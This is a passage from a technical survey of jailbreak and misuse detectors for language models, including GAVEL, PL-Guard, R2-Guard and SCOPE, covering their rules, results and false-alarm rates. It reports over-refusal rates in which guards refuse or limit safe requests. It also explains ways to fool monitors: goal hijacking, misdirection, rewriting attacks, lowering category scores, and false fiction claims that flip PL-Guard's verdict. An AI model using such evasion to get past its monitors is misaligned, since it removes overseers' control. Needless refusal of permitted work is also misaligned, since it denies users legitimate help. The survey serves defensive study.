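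For tests that need a graded score, GAVEL takes the geometric mean of the probabilities of the required elements. Two elements with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give √(0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.10, so one strong element can't make up for a missing one. This effect weakens as a rule gains required elements, since two elements at 0.99 and a third at 0.01 give 0.21.

### How errors build up over the monitoring window

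The model may start creating content long before it generates text telling the reader to click something. GAVEL therefore counts an element as present if the classifier detected it anywhere in a window of preceding tokens. In most experiments, the window covers the whole conversation.

A long window gives the classifier more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly detects an element on a share *p* of tokens, and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one error in *n* tokens is

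1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a detector wrongly flags an element in one of every 10,000 harmless tokens (0.01%), the chance that it does so at least once in 2,000 such tokens is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 18%.

| Tokens in the window | Chance of a false detection if errors are independent | Highest possible chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 500 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 2,000 | 18.1% | 20% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 100% |

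*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives the same formula for monitors of AI agents, along with its limits. If independence is not assumed, the probability can be anywhere from *p* to *np*, capped at 100%. With *p* = 0.01% and 2,000 tokens, the range is 0.01% to 20%.

GAVEL's errors are probably far from independent. Its classifier reads five tokens at a time, and a misleading passage is likely to affect many neighbouring tokens. If the errors came in runs of 20 tokens, the same overall error rate would produce a false detection in only about 1% of 2,000-token windows. The error rate per token is therefore a poor guide to the error rate per conversation. Gao points out that more testing at the lower level cannot fix this, so an operator has to count false alarms over whole conversations.

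Requiring concepts to appear together with AND gives less protection against false alarms than usual if one of them is common in harmless conversations, as Create Content may be. The phishing rule then depends on its three alternatives. If each had an independent 18% chance of being falsely detected in a 2,000-token conversation, at least one would be falsely detected in 45% of such conversations.

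A long window can also cause false alarms even when the classifier makes no mistakes. A user might ask for a birthday poem and, twenty minutes later, for help with a printer. The poem counts as creating content, and "click Print" counts as a directive to click, so the phishing rule fires. A shorter window would avoid this, but it could miss a romance scam in which the scammer builds trust over many exchanges before asking for money.

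If a rule uses NOT to require that some element be absent, one false detection of that element stops the rule from firing until the misclassified token leaves the window. None of the nine rules in the experiments uses NOT.

### Misuse is not the same as a jailbreak attempt

GAVEL detects misuse in a conversation, which only partly overlaps with jailbreak attempts. If a user openly asks for the message about bank passwords and the model writes it, the phishing rule should fire, even though the request isn't a jailbreak attempt. If the user hides the same request in a role-play and the model refuses, the rule may not fire, because the model hasn't created any content.

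None of the 23 elements describes a typical jailbreak tactic, such as telling the model to ignore its rules. A jailbreak attempt on a subject that no GAVEL rule covers, such as chemical weapons, would probably go undetected. Some of the misuse also involves no attacker, as when a chatbot encourages a user's delusions. GAVEL's true positive rates are therefore the share of misuse conversations it detects, not the share of jailbreak attempts.

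### Results on nine kinds of misuse

Rozenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 150 misuse conversations of 7 to 18 exchanges for each of nine categories, and had GPT-5 check them. They used 50 per category to set thresholds and the other 100 for testing. They also generated 500 benign conversations per category on closely related subjects, such as the culture of an ethnic group. The table gives GAVEL's results on Mistral-7B.

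| Misuse | Rule | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Create Content AND (Click/Enter OR Provide/Give OR Personal Information) | 95% | 0% |
| SQL injection, an attack on databases | SQL Query Crafting AND Incorrect SQL Syntax | 89% | 0% |
| Encouraging delusions | Conspiratorial AND (Engage Emotionally OR Masquerade as Human OR Sycophantic) | 90% | 1% |
| Anti-LGBTQ content | Create Content AND LGBTQ+ AND (Threaten OR Spreading Hate Speech) | 100% | 0% |
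| Election propaganda | Create Content AND Electoral Politics | 99% | 1% |
| Racist content | Create Content AND Ethnoracial Identity AND (Threaten OR Spreading Hate Speech) | 99% | 2% |
| Tax authority scam | Threaten AND Taxation | 86% | 0% |
| Romance scam | Engage Emotionally AND (any directive OR Payment Tools) AND (Build Trust OR Masquerade as Human) | 100% | 1% |
| E-commerce scam | Personal Information AND Payment Tools AND any directive | 90% | 4% |

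The paper's other tables give somewhat different figures. The false positive rate for e-commerce scams is 0% in the main comparison and 14% in the test of attention outputs. For racist content, the rates are 0% and 9%. Different thresholds or training runs might explain the differences, but the paper doesn't explain them.

GPT-4.1 also wrote the example texts for the elements, so the classifier may benefit from a shared style. Some rules are broader than the misuse they target. The election rule, as worded, covers a neutral voters' guide as well as propaganda.

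Rozenfeld and colleagues compared GAVEL with eight other safeguards. The table shows averages over the nine categories. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the share of benign conversations that the safeguard does not flag, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Safeguard | Type | AUROC | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | Rules over elements | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0% |
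| Activation classifier | Trained on misuse categories | 0.97 | 0.92 | 7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Guard model | 0.87 | 0.93 | 3% |
| RepBending | Fine-tuned model | 0.87 | 0.87 | 2% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Text classifier | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0% |
| Circuit Breakers | Fine-tuned model | 0.68 | 0.69 | 6% |
| CAST | Activation directions | 0.68 | 0.59 | 60% |
| Google's Perspective | Text classifier | 0.53 | 0.55 | 2% |
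| JBShield | Activation directions | 0.41 | 0.63 | 1% |

Several of these systems were not designed for this task. RepBending and Circuit Breakers train a model to refuse, so the researchers asked the model to repeat each text and counted a refusal as a detection. JBShield detects jailbreaks in prompts, but here it received whole conversations as one string. Its AUROC on romance scams was 0.01, so it scored nearly every benign conversation higher than nearly every scam. Llama Guard 4 was not trained on the nine categories but still came within three points of GAVEL in balanced accuracy.

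The activation classifier is the closest comparison. It also reads attention outputs, but it learned the nine categories directly from 9,000 misuse conversations. It flagged 35% of the benign conversations related to phishing, while GAVEL flagged none. This supports the argument for smaller concepts, since a classifier trained on whole phishing conversations can flag benign conversations on the same subject.

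The order was reversed on ordinary conversations with an AI assistant. GAVEL flagged 8.8% of a sample from the UltraChat collection, compared with 3% for the activation classifier and 1% for JBShield. On DialogSum, a collection of everyday dialogues, GAVEL flagged 0.8%. It may flag more of UltraChat because assistants often create content and give instructions, which many of the nine rules depend on. An operator could not refuse one in eleven harmless conversations, so GAVEL's low false positive rate on the generated conversations doesn't show that it is ready for general use.

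### Other languages, models and datasets

Rozenfeld and colleagues tested four of the rules in Spanish and Mandarin, with a classifier trained only on English texts. Detection rates were 95% to 97% in Spanish, 86% to 98% in Mandarin, and 86% to 100% in English. False positive rates were at most 2%. The elements therefore seem to depend little on the language, at least in these three.

The researchers also applied GAVEL to Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and a Gemma model with four billion parameters. The example texts and rules stayed the same, but each model needed its own recorded activations and classifier. Smaller models sometimes had noisier activations. The researchers say that combining several elements partly offset this noise.

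When software generated all the elements and rules, detection rates on existing datasets were 76% for phishing advice, 97% for political risk, and 91% and 98% for two kinds of hate speech. The paper gives no false positive rates for these tests.

GAVEL's classifier takes about 150 megabytes of graphics memory and adds 0.21 milliseconds to the 31.8 that Mistral-7B needs for each token, an increase of less than 1%. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals*, which reports on GAVEL's presentation at the Black Hat USA 2026 security conference, describes GAVEL as still a research project.

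### Tests with disguised misuse

The researchers also compared GAVEL with GPT-4, which judged the text of each conversation by the same definitions. They then disguised the misuse in three ways. Misdirection surrounds it with harmless text, goal hijacking adds instructions meant to override the monitor's own, and evasion uses a language model to make the misuse less obvious. These are the average true positive rates over the nine categories.

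| Test | GAVEL | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 94% | 94% |
| Misdirection | 94% | 23% |
| Goal hijacking | 94% | 56% |
| Evasion | 95% | 84% |

GAVEL's design explains much of the first two results. When the window covers the whole conversation, adding harmless text can't remove an element the classifier has already detected. Goal hijacking works on a monitor that follows instructions in the text, which GAVEL's classifier doesn't do. Evasion is a harder test for GAVEL because it changes the misuse itself. Evasion reduced GAVEL's detection of tax authority scams from 86% to 71%, while GPT-4 still detected 91% of them.

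None of the three disguises targets the elements in a rule, so the results don't measure resistance to adaptive attacks. Rozenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might obtain harmful help without activating those elements. They expect this to be difficult, because a scam that relies on threats has to contain threats, but they leave the test to future work.

### Adding a rule and adding an element

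According to Rozenfeld and colleagues, GAVEL's main practical benefit is that operators can change their safeguards without retraining the model or the detector. This works as long as the new rule uses existing elements. For instance, an operator who wanted to stop the model writing extortion letters could add "refuse if Create Content AND Threaten AND Payment Tools" and use it at once. The operator would still need to test the rule on harmless conversations, such as a discussion of a crime novel.

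Adding a missing element takes much more work. Someone has to write or generate a few hundred example texts, run them through the model to record its activations, retrain the classifier with an extra output and set a threshold for that output. All the elements share one classifier, so retraining could change how well it detects the old ones, and an operator would have to test the existing rules again. Each model that uses the new element needs its own recorded activations and retrained classifier.

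The researchers' own example suggests that elements will often be missing. They tested GAVEL on a chatbot that secretly promotes a medical service while claiming to give neutral advice. Their rule was

Healthcare AND (Being Deceptive OR Promoting) AND (Build Trust OR Role Playing)

Only Build Trust was among the original 23 elements, so the rule required four new ones. With them, GAVEL detected 73% of the 250 deceptive conversations, compared with 24% for GPT-4, and wrongly flagged 1 of 100 harmless ones.

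To reduce this work, Rozenfeld and colleagues provide a tool in which language models draft rules from a description of the misuse, identify missing elements and generate the example texts. Another model checks the results. The tool can also generate conversations for testing the new rules. But if one model writes both the training texts and the test conversations, the test may not reveal misunderstandings that appear in both.

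## Rules over concepts judged from the text

Some detectors, unlike GAVEL, don't need access to activations because they get their predicates by asking narrow questions about the text. A language model or a small classifier answers the questions, and software combines the answers using explicit rules. By contrast, a guard model given a written policy both interprets the text and applies the policy. Even when these jobs are separated, an attacker can still try to manipulate the model that answers the questions, because it has to read the attacker's text.

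### Combining uncertain answers

Suppose a language model reads a prompt and gives these invented probabilities for four predicates.

| Predicate | Probability |
|---|---|
| The topic is dangerous | 0.7 |
| The user wants operational detail | 0.8 |
| The setting is educational | 0.3 |
| The prompt uses role-play | 0.5 |

The operator flags a prompt if at least one of two rules is true. Rule one requires a dangerous topic and a request for operational detail, in a setting that is not educational. Rule two requires a dangerous topic and role-play. If the predicates are independent, the probability of each rule is a product:

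rule one = 0.7 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.392

rule two = 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35

Treating the rules as independent too would give 1 − (1 − 0.392) × (1 − 0.35) = 0.605 for the chance that at least one is true. That is too high. Both rules need a dangerous topic, so they tend to be true or false together. The correct calculation counts the shared predicate once:

either rule = 0.7 × [1 − (1 − 0.8 × 0.7) × (1 − 0.5)] = 0.546

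With a threshold of 0.6, the mistake would change the verdict.

ProbLog, a programming language for probabilistic logic, handles shared predicates correctly. In effect, it considers every combination of true and false predicates, called a possible world, and adds up the probabilities of the worlds in which a rule holds. Four predicates give 16 worlds. ProbLog treats the predicates as independent unless the programmer specifies otherwise, but they may not be, because a model that misreads a prompt may get several answers wrong at once.

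An attacker can also exploit the NOT in rule one. If the prompt raises the model's probability that the setting is educational from 0.3 to 0.9, the probability of rule one falls to 0.056 and the probability that either rule is true falls to 0.378. The logic is still correct, but the detector no longer flags the prompt at a threshold of 0.5.

### How PL-Guard reaches a verdict

*PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses ProbLog to check a chatbot's answers. After the chatbot drafts an answer, a language model reads the request and the draft and judges whether each predicate is true, without writing an explanation. The software takes the probabilities of two possible next tokens, "True" and "False", and rescales them to add up to 1, as Shieldstral does with "yes" and "no". If the model gives 0.6 to "True" and 0.2 to "False", the predicate has a probability of 0.75.

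The main version of PL-Guard has 16 predicates. Eight rules describe unsafe compliance, in which the chatbot gives harmful help. One is true if the user asks for help with hacking or phishing and the draft provides steps. Five others describe over-refusal, such as refusing a request that uses a violent word figuratively.

PL-Guard acts on the most probable rule of each kind. If any unsafe-compliance rule has a probability above 0.5, it instructs the chatbot to refuse or rewrite. Otherwise, if any over-refusal rule does, it instructs the chatbot to answer helpfully. If neither does, it recommends keeping the draft. Chatterji and colleagues chose this method because many weakly supported rules in a long policy could otherwise add up to a high probability of a violation. The drawback is that it would not flag a prompt like the invented one above, whose most probable rule reaches only 0.392,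 although the probability that at least one rule is true is 0.546.

A reader can check PL-Guard's reasoning by hand. When asked "How do I blow up a balloon?", the chatbot refused. The judging model gave a probability of 0.867 to "the response refuses" and 0.621 to "the context is benign". PL-Guard multiplied these to get 0.539 (the rounded figures give 0.538), which was just above the threshold, so it correctly recommended answering the question. That result depends on the two predicates being independent. If they are not, the probability that both are true could be anywhere from 0.488 to 0.621.

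The second published trace concerns a request for another person's official record, which *XSTest* labels unsafe. The model assigned probabilities of 0.060 to the request being harmful and 0.107 to the response being harmful, so ProbLog put unsafe compliance at 0.006. The rule worked as written, but the model missed the privacy risk. Chatterji and colleagues suggest adding predicates for third-party records and for the user's authorisation. They also point out that the final answer, which directed the user to the appropriate government office, was arguably safe.

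### Fewer harmful answers and more refusals

Chatterji and colleagues tested PL-Guard on all 450 *XSTest* prompts (250 safe and 200 unsafe). Every method used the same chatbot, Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-3, which also judged the predicates. A separate model, Qwen3.5, evaluated the final answers.

| Method | Safe requests refused or needlessly limited | Unsafe requests given harmful help | Seconds per prompt |
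|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone | 2.0% | 22.0% | 12.3 |
| Written policy in the chatbot's prompt | 33.2% | 0.0% | 14.8 |
| Model judge with a written verdict | 5.2% | 6.0% | 33.4 |
| PL-Guard | 14.4% | 0.5% | 30.4 |

Compared with the model judge, PL-Guard prevented 11 more harmful answers and wrongly refused or limited 23 more safe requests. Whether this is an improvement depends on the relative severity of the two errors. A simple search for refusal phrases also found more over-refusal with PL-Guard (34.0%) than with the judge (15.2%), though the size of the difference depends on the evaluator.

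More detailed policies helped up to a point. With four predicates, PL-Guard refused or limited 16.4% of the safe requests and gave harmful help on 2.0% of the unsafe ones. With 16 predicates, these rates fell to 14.4% and 0.5%, and 24 predicates brought no further improvement. The fall from 2.0% to 0.5% is a difference of three answers out of 200. The researchers wrote the policies for *XSTest*, with help from GPT-5.5, and compared them on the same prompts they used for the main result, so a new set of prompts would be a harder test.

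*XSTest* contains plain requests, so the experiment doesn't measure how well PL-Guard handles jailbreak attempts. Restricting the judging model to "True" and "False" keeps its output short, but wording in the request can still shift the probabilities. Embedded instructions similarly misled GPT-4 when it served as a monitor in GAVEL's tests.

PL-Guard's unsafe-compliance rules make no exception for fiction or education, so a false claim of either can't cancel them directly. The over-refusal rules are more vulnerable to such claims. Suppose the chatbot correctly refuses a harmful request disguised as fiction. The unsafe-compliance scores stay low because the response contains no harmful steps. If the judging model assigns 0.9 to "fictional context" and 0.95 to "the response refuses", the over-refusal rule reaches 0.855, and PL-Guard recommends answering the harmful request. The chatbot may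 refuse again, but the published design includes no second check.

### Rules that connect categories of harm in R2-Guard

*R2-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2025) uses rules to revise probabilities, whereas PL-Guard's rules leave the probabilities of its predicates unchanged. The detector collects scores for categories such as self-harm and violence from existing text classifiers, including Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation service, along with an initial probability that the text is unsafe. It then applies 52 rules, of which 35 are "direct" rules that connect a category to the verdict, as in "self-harm implies unsafe". The other 17 connect categories to one another, as in "weapon use implies violence".

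R2-Guard's reasoning component can be a Markov logic network, which gives every possible world a weight:

weight of a world = (product of its predicates' probabilities) × e^(sum of the weights of the rules that hold)

A false predicate contributes 1 minus its probability to the product. In an invented example, "self-harm" has a probability of 0.6, "unsafe" has a starting probability of 0.4, and the rule "self-harm implies unsafe" has a weight of 2. Since e² is about 7.39, worlds that satisfy the rule count about 7.39 times as much as they would without it.

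| Self-harm | Unsafe | Product of probabilities | Does the rule hold? | Weight of the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.24 | Yes | 1.77 |
| No | Yes | 0.16 | Yes | 1.18 |
| Yes | No | 0.36 | No | 0.36 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.24 | Yes | 1.77 |

The two unsafe worlds account for 2.95 of the total weight of 5.08, so the probability of "unsafe" rises from 0.40 to 0.58. In Kang and Li's own example, a passage about a woman who wants to hurt herself scores below 0.5 in every category shown and has an initial unsafe probability of 0.48. The rules raise that probability to 0.63.

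The number of worlds doubles with each added predicate. Twenty categories and the verdict would give 2²¹, or about 2.1 million worlds. Kang and Li therefore also use a probabilistic circuit, which groups related categories and processes one group at a time. Four groups of five, each with the verdict added, would need 4 × 2⁶ = 256 worlds. In their tests, the circuit was as accurate as the full network and took 6% of the time.

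The rule weights can be learned from labelled texts or from simulated scores. In the simulation, the software draws random category scores, discards those that contradict the rules, and labels an example unsafe if any score exceeds 0.5. The resulting weights average 5.57, which makes the rules almost absolute, since satisfying a typical rule multiplies a world's weight by about 260.

Kang and Li measured accuracy by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. R2-Guard averaged 0.882 on six collections of safe and unsafe texts, compared with 0.772 for Llama Guard. The most informative baseline, which takes the highest score from the same category classifiers and uses no rules, averaged 0.833. Adding only the direct rules raised this to 0.841, and adding the rules between categories raised it to 0.882, so most of the gain came from the rules between categories. A logic tensor network,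 which approximates AND by multiplication and OR by addition, averaged 0.835. In the example of the two rules, addition would have given 0.742 instead of 0.546.

### R2-Guard on jailbreak attempts

Kang and Li also tested the detectors on AdvBench, a set of harmful prompts, before and after applying several attacks to the prompts. The table shows the share of prompts each detector flagged at a threshold of 0.5. GCG adds text optimised by software, in this case against a small model trained to imitate R2-Guard. PAIR and TAP use a language model to rewrite the request.

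| Detector | No attack | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2-Guard (Markov logic network) | 100% | 97.3% | 94.8% | 58.1% | 37.5% |
| Highest category score | 88.3% | 65.6% | 80.2% | 55.7% | 27.8% |
| Logic tensor network | 93.2% | 84.4% | 80.2% | 84.8% | 20.2% |
| Aegis, a guard model | 89.5% | 85.7% | 82.1% | 83.3% | 29.8% |
| Llama Guard | 82.4% | 61.2% | 73.8% | 49.1% | 10.1% |

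R2-Guard did best against added text and templates but missed many rewritten requests. Kang and Li write that it remained much better than the other detectors on PAIR and TAP, but Aegis and the logic tensor network both flagged far more of the PAIR prompts. Kang and Li attribute R2-Guard's decline to rewriting that made some requests less harmful, such as replacing a gun with a water gun. If that explains most of the misses, the detectors that flagged over 80% of the PAIR prompts raised many false alarms, unless the attack produced different prompts for each detector.

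AdvBench contains no harmless prompts, so a detector that flagged every prompt would score 100%. This matters for R2-Guard because a rule of the form "category implies unsafe" can only raise the probability of "unsafe". If all the rules had this form and very large weights, ten independent categories with a probability of 5% each would raise the probability of "unsafe" from 0.40 to 0.53. AUPRC, like AUROC, covers all thresholds, so it doesn't measure how often the rules would push harmless prompts above a threshold of 0.5.

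Kang and Li argue that the rules make attacks harder, because an attacker has to lower the unsafe score while keeping the category scores consistent with the rules. But an implication holds whenever its first part is false, so "self-harm implies unsafe" holds for any text that isn't about self-harm, and all the rules hold if every category is absent. An attacker who lowers all the category scores together can therefore still satisfy the rules. The rules help when some classifiers detect the harm and others miss it, which may be why they helped more against added text than against rewritten requests.

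### Compiling a policy into questions and code in SCOPE

Fixed logical rules are awkward for policies that involve counting or checking one part of a text against another. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) turns a written policy into a Python program. The program sends narrow questions to a small language model, uses ordinary functions to extract or count things exactly, and combines the results in code. For example, one program audits an automated critic that reviews fitness-coaching messages. It uses five questions and two counting functions to check the message for violations, and two more questions to check whether the critic's reasons match the violations found.

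SCOPE begins with one question that contains the whole policy. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model than the one that will answer the questions, then revises the program in a loop:

1. The program runs on the current examples and records every question, the text it was asked about, and the answer.
2. The stronger model works backwards from each wrong verdict to find the question or the piece of code responsible, then rewrites it. It has to justify every change by a clause in the policy.
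3. Two generators write new examples on which the program is likely to depart from the policy. One looks for errors in individual questions, and the other for errors in the program as a whole.
4. A "teacher" model labels the new examples without seeing the intended answers. SCOPE keeps an example only if the two labels agree.

The loop stops after eight rounds, or earlier if accuracy on the current examples reaches 98%. SCOPE then returns the program that did best on the original human-labelled examples.

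Mazza and Levi tested SCOPE on four policy-enforcement tasks, none of which is jailbreak detection. The programs had to audit the critic, judge whether a customer-service agent escalated a complaint at the right time, judge whether a research agent's plan was valid, and identify which items on a financial dashboard a user meant. The table gives test accuracy with GPT-5.4 nano answering the questions. For the dashboard task, the score measures the overlap between the chosen items and the correct ones.

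| Method | Critic audit | Escalation | Research plan | Dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole policy in one prompt | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Best automatic prompt optimiser | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| AFlow, which also searches for programs | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| SCOPE | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

Breaking up the policy made the choice of model less important. Moving from the weakest to the strongest of three models raised average accuracy by 26 percentage points with prompt optimisation, but by only 9 with SCOPE. Without the generated counterexamples, SCOPE's accuracy fell by about four to six percentage points on three tasks and didn't change on the escalation task.

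The researchers measured stability by running the dashboard task five times. With SCOPE programs, two open-weight models changed their answer at least once on 5 to 7% of the examples. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which received the whole policy, did so on 37% and 26%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the programs, because the open-weight models ran with reasoning disabled and the other two reasoned before answering. Stable answers can be wrong, and an attacker who finds a prompt that fools a stable detector can expect it to work again.

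SCOPE's counterexamples test whether the program matches the policy, but Mazza and Levi did not test whether text could manipulate the small model that answers the questions. That model receives a narrow question and often only part of the input, which may limit its exposure to misleading context, but it is still a language model processing untrusted text. The extractors are less vulnerable to manipulation, since a function that counts sentences returns the same number regardless of their content. However, few of the judgments needed to recognise a jailbreak can be reduced to counting.

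### Linguistic features in a clinical-training chatbot

*Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) applies named concepts to jailbreak detection on 2-Sigma, a platform where medical students practise by talking to simulated patients. Its definition of a jailbreak is unusually broad and includes messages such as "Tell me about your family history. Any clowns?" The definition covers messages that become unprofessional, irrelevant, unethical or out of context as the student tries to steer the chatbot towards unsafe, inappropriate or off-task behaviour.

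The data consists of 2,302 prompts from 158 conversations. Two annotators labelled each prompt as a jailbreak or not, and six rated its professionalism, medical relevance, ethical behaviour and contextual distraction. The researchers trained small language models from the BERT family to predict the average ratings, then selected the best model for each feature. A second classifier turns the four predicted ratings into a verdict, so a reviewer can see, for instance, that a prompt scored low on medical relevance.

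Nguyen and colleagues tested seven classifiers on 11 held-out conversations containing 281 prompts. The one with the highest F1 score was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It had a precision of 74.6%, a recall of 82.0% and an F1 score of 0.78. These figures correspond to detecting 50 of 61 jailbreaks and wrongly flagging 17 of the 220 other prompts, a false positive rate of 7.7%. Logistic regression, which uses a simpler and more readable linear formula, worked about as well on this small test set, finding two more jailbreaks and raising five more false alarms.

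When the random forest received human ratings instead of predicted ones, its F1 score rose to 0.85, so errors in the predicted features explain only part of the shortfall. The definition of a jailbreak also helped raise this score, because it refers to much the same qualities as the four features.

BERT models of this kind don't follow instructions, so a prompt can't tell them what rating to give, but they can still misjudge text. The unfinished message "Jimmy you have any kind" received low ratings and caused a false alarm, although the student apparently meant to ask an ordinary question. Other errors would have occurred even with correct ratings. Some students politely asked the chatbot for answers they were supposed to work out themselves. The detector missed these requests because they were professional and medically relevant, and none of its four features measures whether a student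 is doing the exercise.

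## Accuracy at a tolerable rate of false alarms

Researchers usually test detectors on about as many attacks as harmless prompts. Attacks are probably far rarer on a real service, so a false positive rate that looks moderate in a balanced test can produce hundreds of false alarms for every correct flag.

### When attacks are rare

The best rule in *LLMSymGuard* had a true positive rate of 78.8% and a false positive rate of 21.6%. In the original test, with 250 jailbreak attempts and 250 harmless prompts, 197 of its 251 flags were correct. If a chatbot received 100,000 prompts, of which 100 were jailbreak attempts, the rule would catch about 79 of the attempts at those rates and wrongly flag about 21,600 of the 99,900 harmless prompts, so only one flag in 275 would be correct.

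The ratio of correct flags to false alarms depends on two things:

correct flags / false alarms = (attacks / harmless prompts) × (true positive rate / false positive rate)

The first factor, which comes from the traffic, is 1/999 here, and the second, which comes from the detector, is 78.8 / 21.6 = 3.6. For half of all flags to be correct, the true positive rate would have to be 999 times the false positive rate. A detector that catches 78.8% of attacks could therefore have a false positive rate of at most 0.079%.

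| False positive rate | False alarms | Attacks caught | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21.6% | 21,578 | 79 | 0.4% |
| 5% | 4,995 | 79 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 999 | 79 | 7.3% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 79 | 44% |
| 0.05% | 50 | 79 | 61% |

A test with a few hundred harmless prompts is too small to distinguish between the lower rows of this table. Llama Guard flagged none of the 250 harmless questions in the *LLMSymGuard* test, but a detector with an actual false positive rate of 1.2% would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. At that rate, it would raise about 1,200 false alarms in 100,000 prompts while catching 39 attacks. As a rule of thumb, a test with *n* harmless prompts and no false alarms rules out rates above 3/*n* with 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, researchers need about 3,000 harmless prompts that resemble real traffic, with no false alarms.

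Companies that operate chatbots have enough traffic to measure low false positive rates. Anthropic's cascade of a linear probe and a text classifier flagged 0.05% of a month's queries. Some of those flags may have been correct, so the false positive rate was probably no higher than that. The true positive rate on this traffic is unknown because nobody knows how many attacks it contained.

A detector with this many false alarms could still serve as the first stage of a cascade. But the *LLMSymGuard* rule would send about 22% of traffic to the second stage, roughly four times as much as Anthropic's probe, and the 21 attacks that the rule missed would never reach that stage.

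### Why published scores rarely compare

The choice of harmless test prompts can affect a detector's false positive rate more than the detector's design does. GAVEL, for example, flagged a far larger share of ordinary chats than of generated conversations on subjects close to its rules. LLMSymGuard was tested on general questions, JBShield on general instructions, and PL-Guard on the harmless but alarming-sounding prompts in XSTest.

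JBShield and *LLMSymGuard* both choose the threshold that maximises the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, which gives a percentage point of each rate equal weight. If 100 of 100,000 prompts are attacks, one point of the true positive rate is one attack, while one point of the false positive rate is 999 harmless prompts. A threshold chosen this way is therefore far too low for most real services.

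An F1 score hides the trade-off altogether. On equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts,

F1 = 2 × true positive rate / (1 + true positive rate + false positive rate)

JBShield's average of 0.94 could mean that it caught 89% of attacks with no false alarms, or that it caught every attack but also flagged 13% of harmless prompts. In the example, flagging 13% would produce more than 12,000 false alarms.

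The accuracy of activation-based detectors also depends on the model they monitor, as JBShield's scores on Puzzler attacks showed. Finally, the studies differ in what they detect, from misuse without any jailbreak in GAVEL to off-topic jokes in clinical training.

| System | Test set | Threshold rule | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JBShield | Nine attack sets on five models | Largest difference between the two rates on calibration prompts | Not clearly reported ("accuracy" of 95%) | Not reported for the main test |
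| *LLMSymGuard*, best rule | 250 disguised harmful requests, 250 general questions | Largest difference, apparently on the test prompts | 78.8% | 21.6% |
| Llama-Guard-3-1B | Same prompts as *LLMSymGuard* | The model's own verdict | 39.2% | 0% (0 of 250) |
| GAVEL | Nine kinds of generated misuse | Set on separate conversations | 94% | About 1% on related subjects, 8.8% on ordinary chats |
| R2-Guard | Harmful prompts under four attacks | 0.5 | 37.5% to 97.3% | Not reported |
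| PL-Guard | 450 *XSTest* prompts, none of them jailbreaks | 0.5 | Not reported (0.5% of unsafe requests got harmful help) | Not reported (14.4% of safe requests refused or limited) |
| Random forest for clinical training | 281 student messages | Vote of decision trees | 82.0% | 7.7% |
| Linear probe of Cunningham and colleagues | About 7,000 stored exchanges | 0.1% refusals on WildChat | Not reported (attack success rate of 1.4%) | About 0.1% at most on WildChat |

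Only *LLMSymGuard* and Llama Guard share a test set, and their false-alarm rates are very different. A fair comparison would require raising *LLMSymGuard*'s threshold until it flagged as few harmless questions as Llama Guard, then checking which caught more attacks. But Aswal and Hudelot report only the best setting for each rule.

### SAE features against raw activations

A controlled experiment compares two classifiers that use the same model, prompts and labels and differ only in their input. One takes the raw activations as input, which researchers call dense because nearly all the values are nonzero, and the other takes SAE features, which people can name.

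In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained classifiers on 4,046 examples to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. They labelled prompts by what the user wanted, so a harmful request inside a jailbreak counted as harmful even if the model no longer refused it, while a request to count the words in a harmful text counted as harmless. To test generalisation, they used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, including harmless prompts that sound toxic and two jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

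The linear probe on raw activations had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. A classifier with about 20 features separated familiar prompts almost perfectly but did clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. The SAE had learned from ordinary text, so the researchers trained it further on chat conversations, which closed about half of the gap.

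Smith and colleagues had expected the reverse, because a classifier restricted to a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in its training data, such as the formatting of one dataset. To test whether the SAE itself was losing information, they trained linear probes on its reconstruction of each activation vector. These probes scored about 0.002 lower than probes trained on the original vectors for familiar test prompts, and 0.04 to 0.05 lower for unfamiliar ones. The information the SAE leaves out therefore seems to matter most for prompts unlike those in the training data.

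The SAE did help the linear probe by exposing a flaw in the data. In an early version, only the harmless examples contained questions, which the researchers noticed because an SAE feature for question marks was among the best at separating the two groups. They corrected this and several other differences before training the final classifiers. Otherwise, the linear probe might have learned to treat a question mark as a sign of harmlessness.

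A detector with an AUROC of 0.999 can also raise too many false alarms. At that AUROC, an average of 0.1% of harmless prompts score higher than a harmful one. Suppose nine out of ten harmful prompts score higher than every harmless prompt, while 1% of harmless prompts score higher than each of the remaining harmful prompts. The AUROC is still 0.999, but an operator who wants to catch every attack must accept a false positive rate of 1%, or 999 false alarms in the example.

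SAEs could be better suited to concepts other than harmful intent. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared the two kinds of input on 113 yes-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. For each task, they tried several methods and kept whichever did best on validation data. Adding SAE classifiers to five ordinary methods changed the choice on 14 tasks and slightly lowered the average score on the test data.

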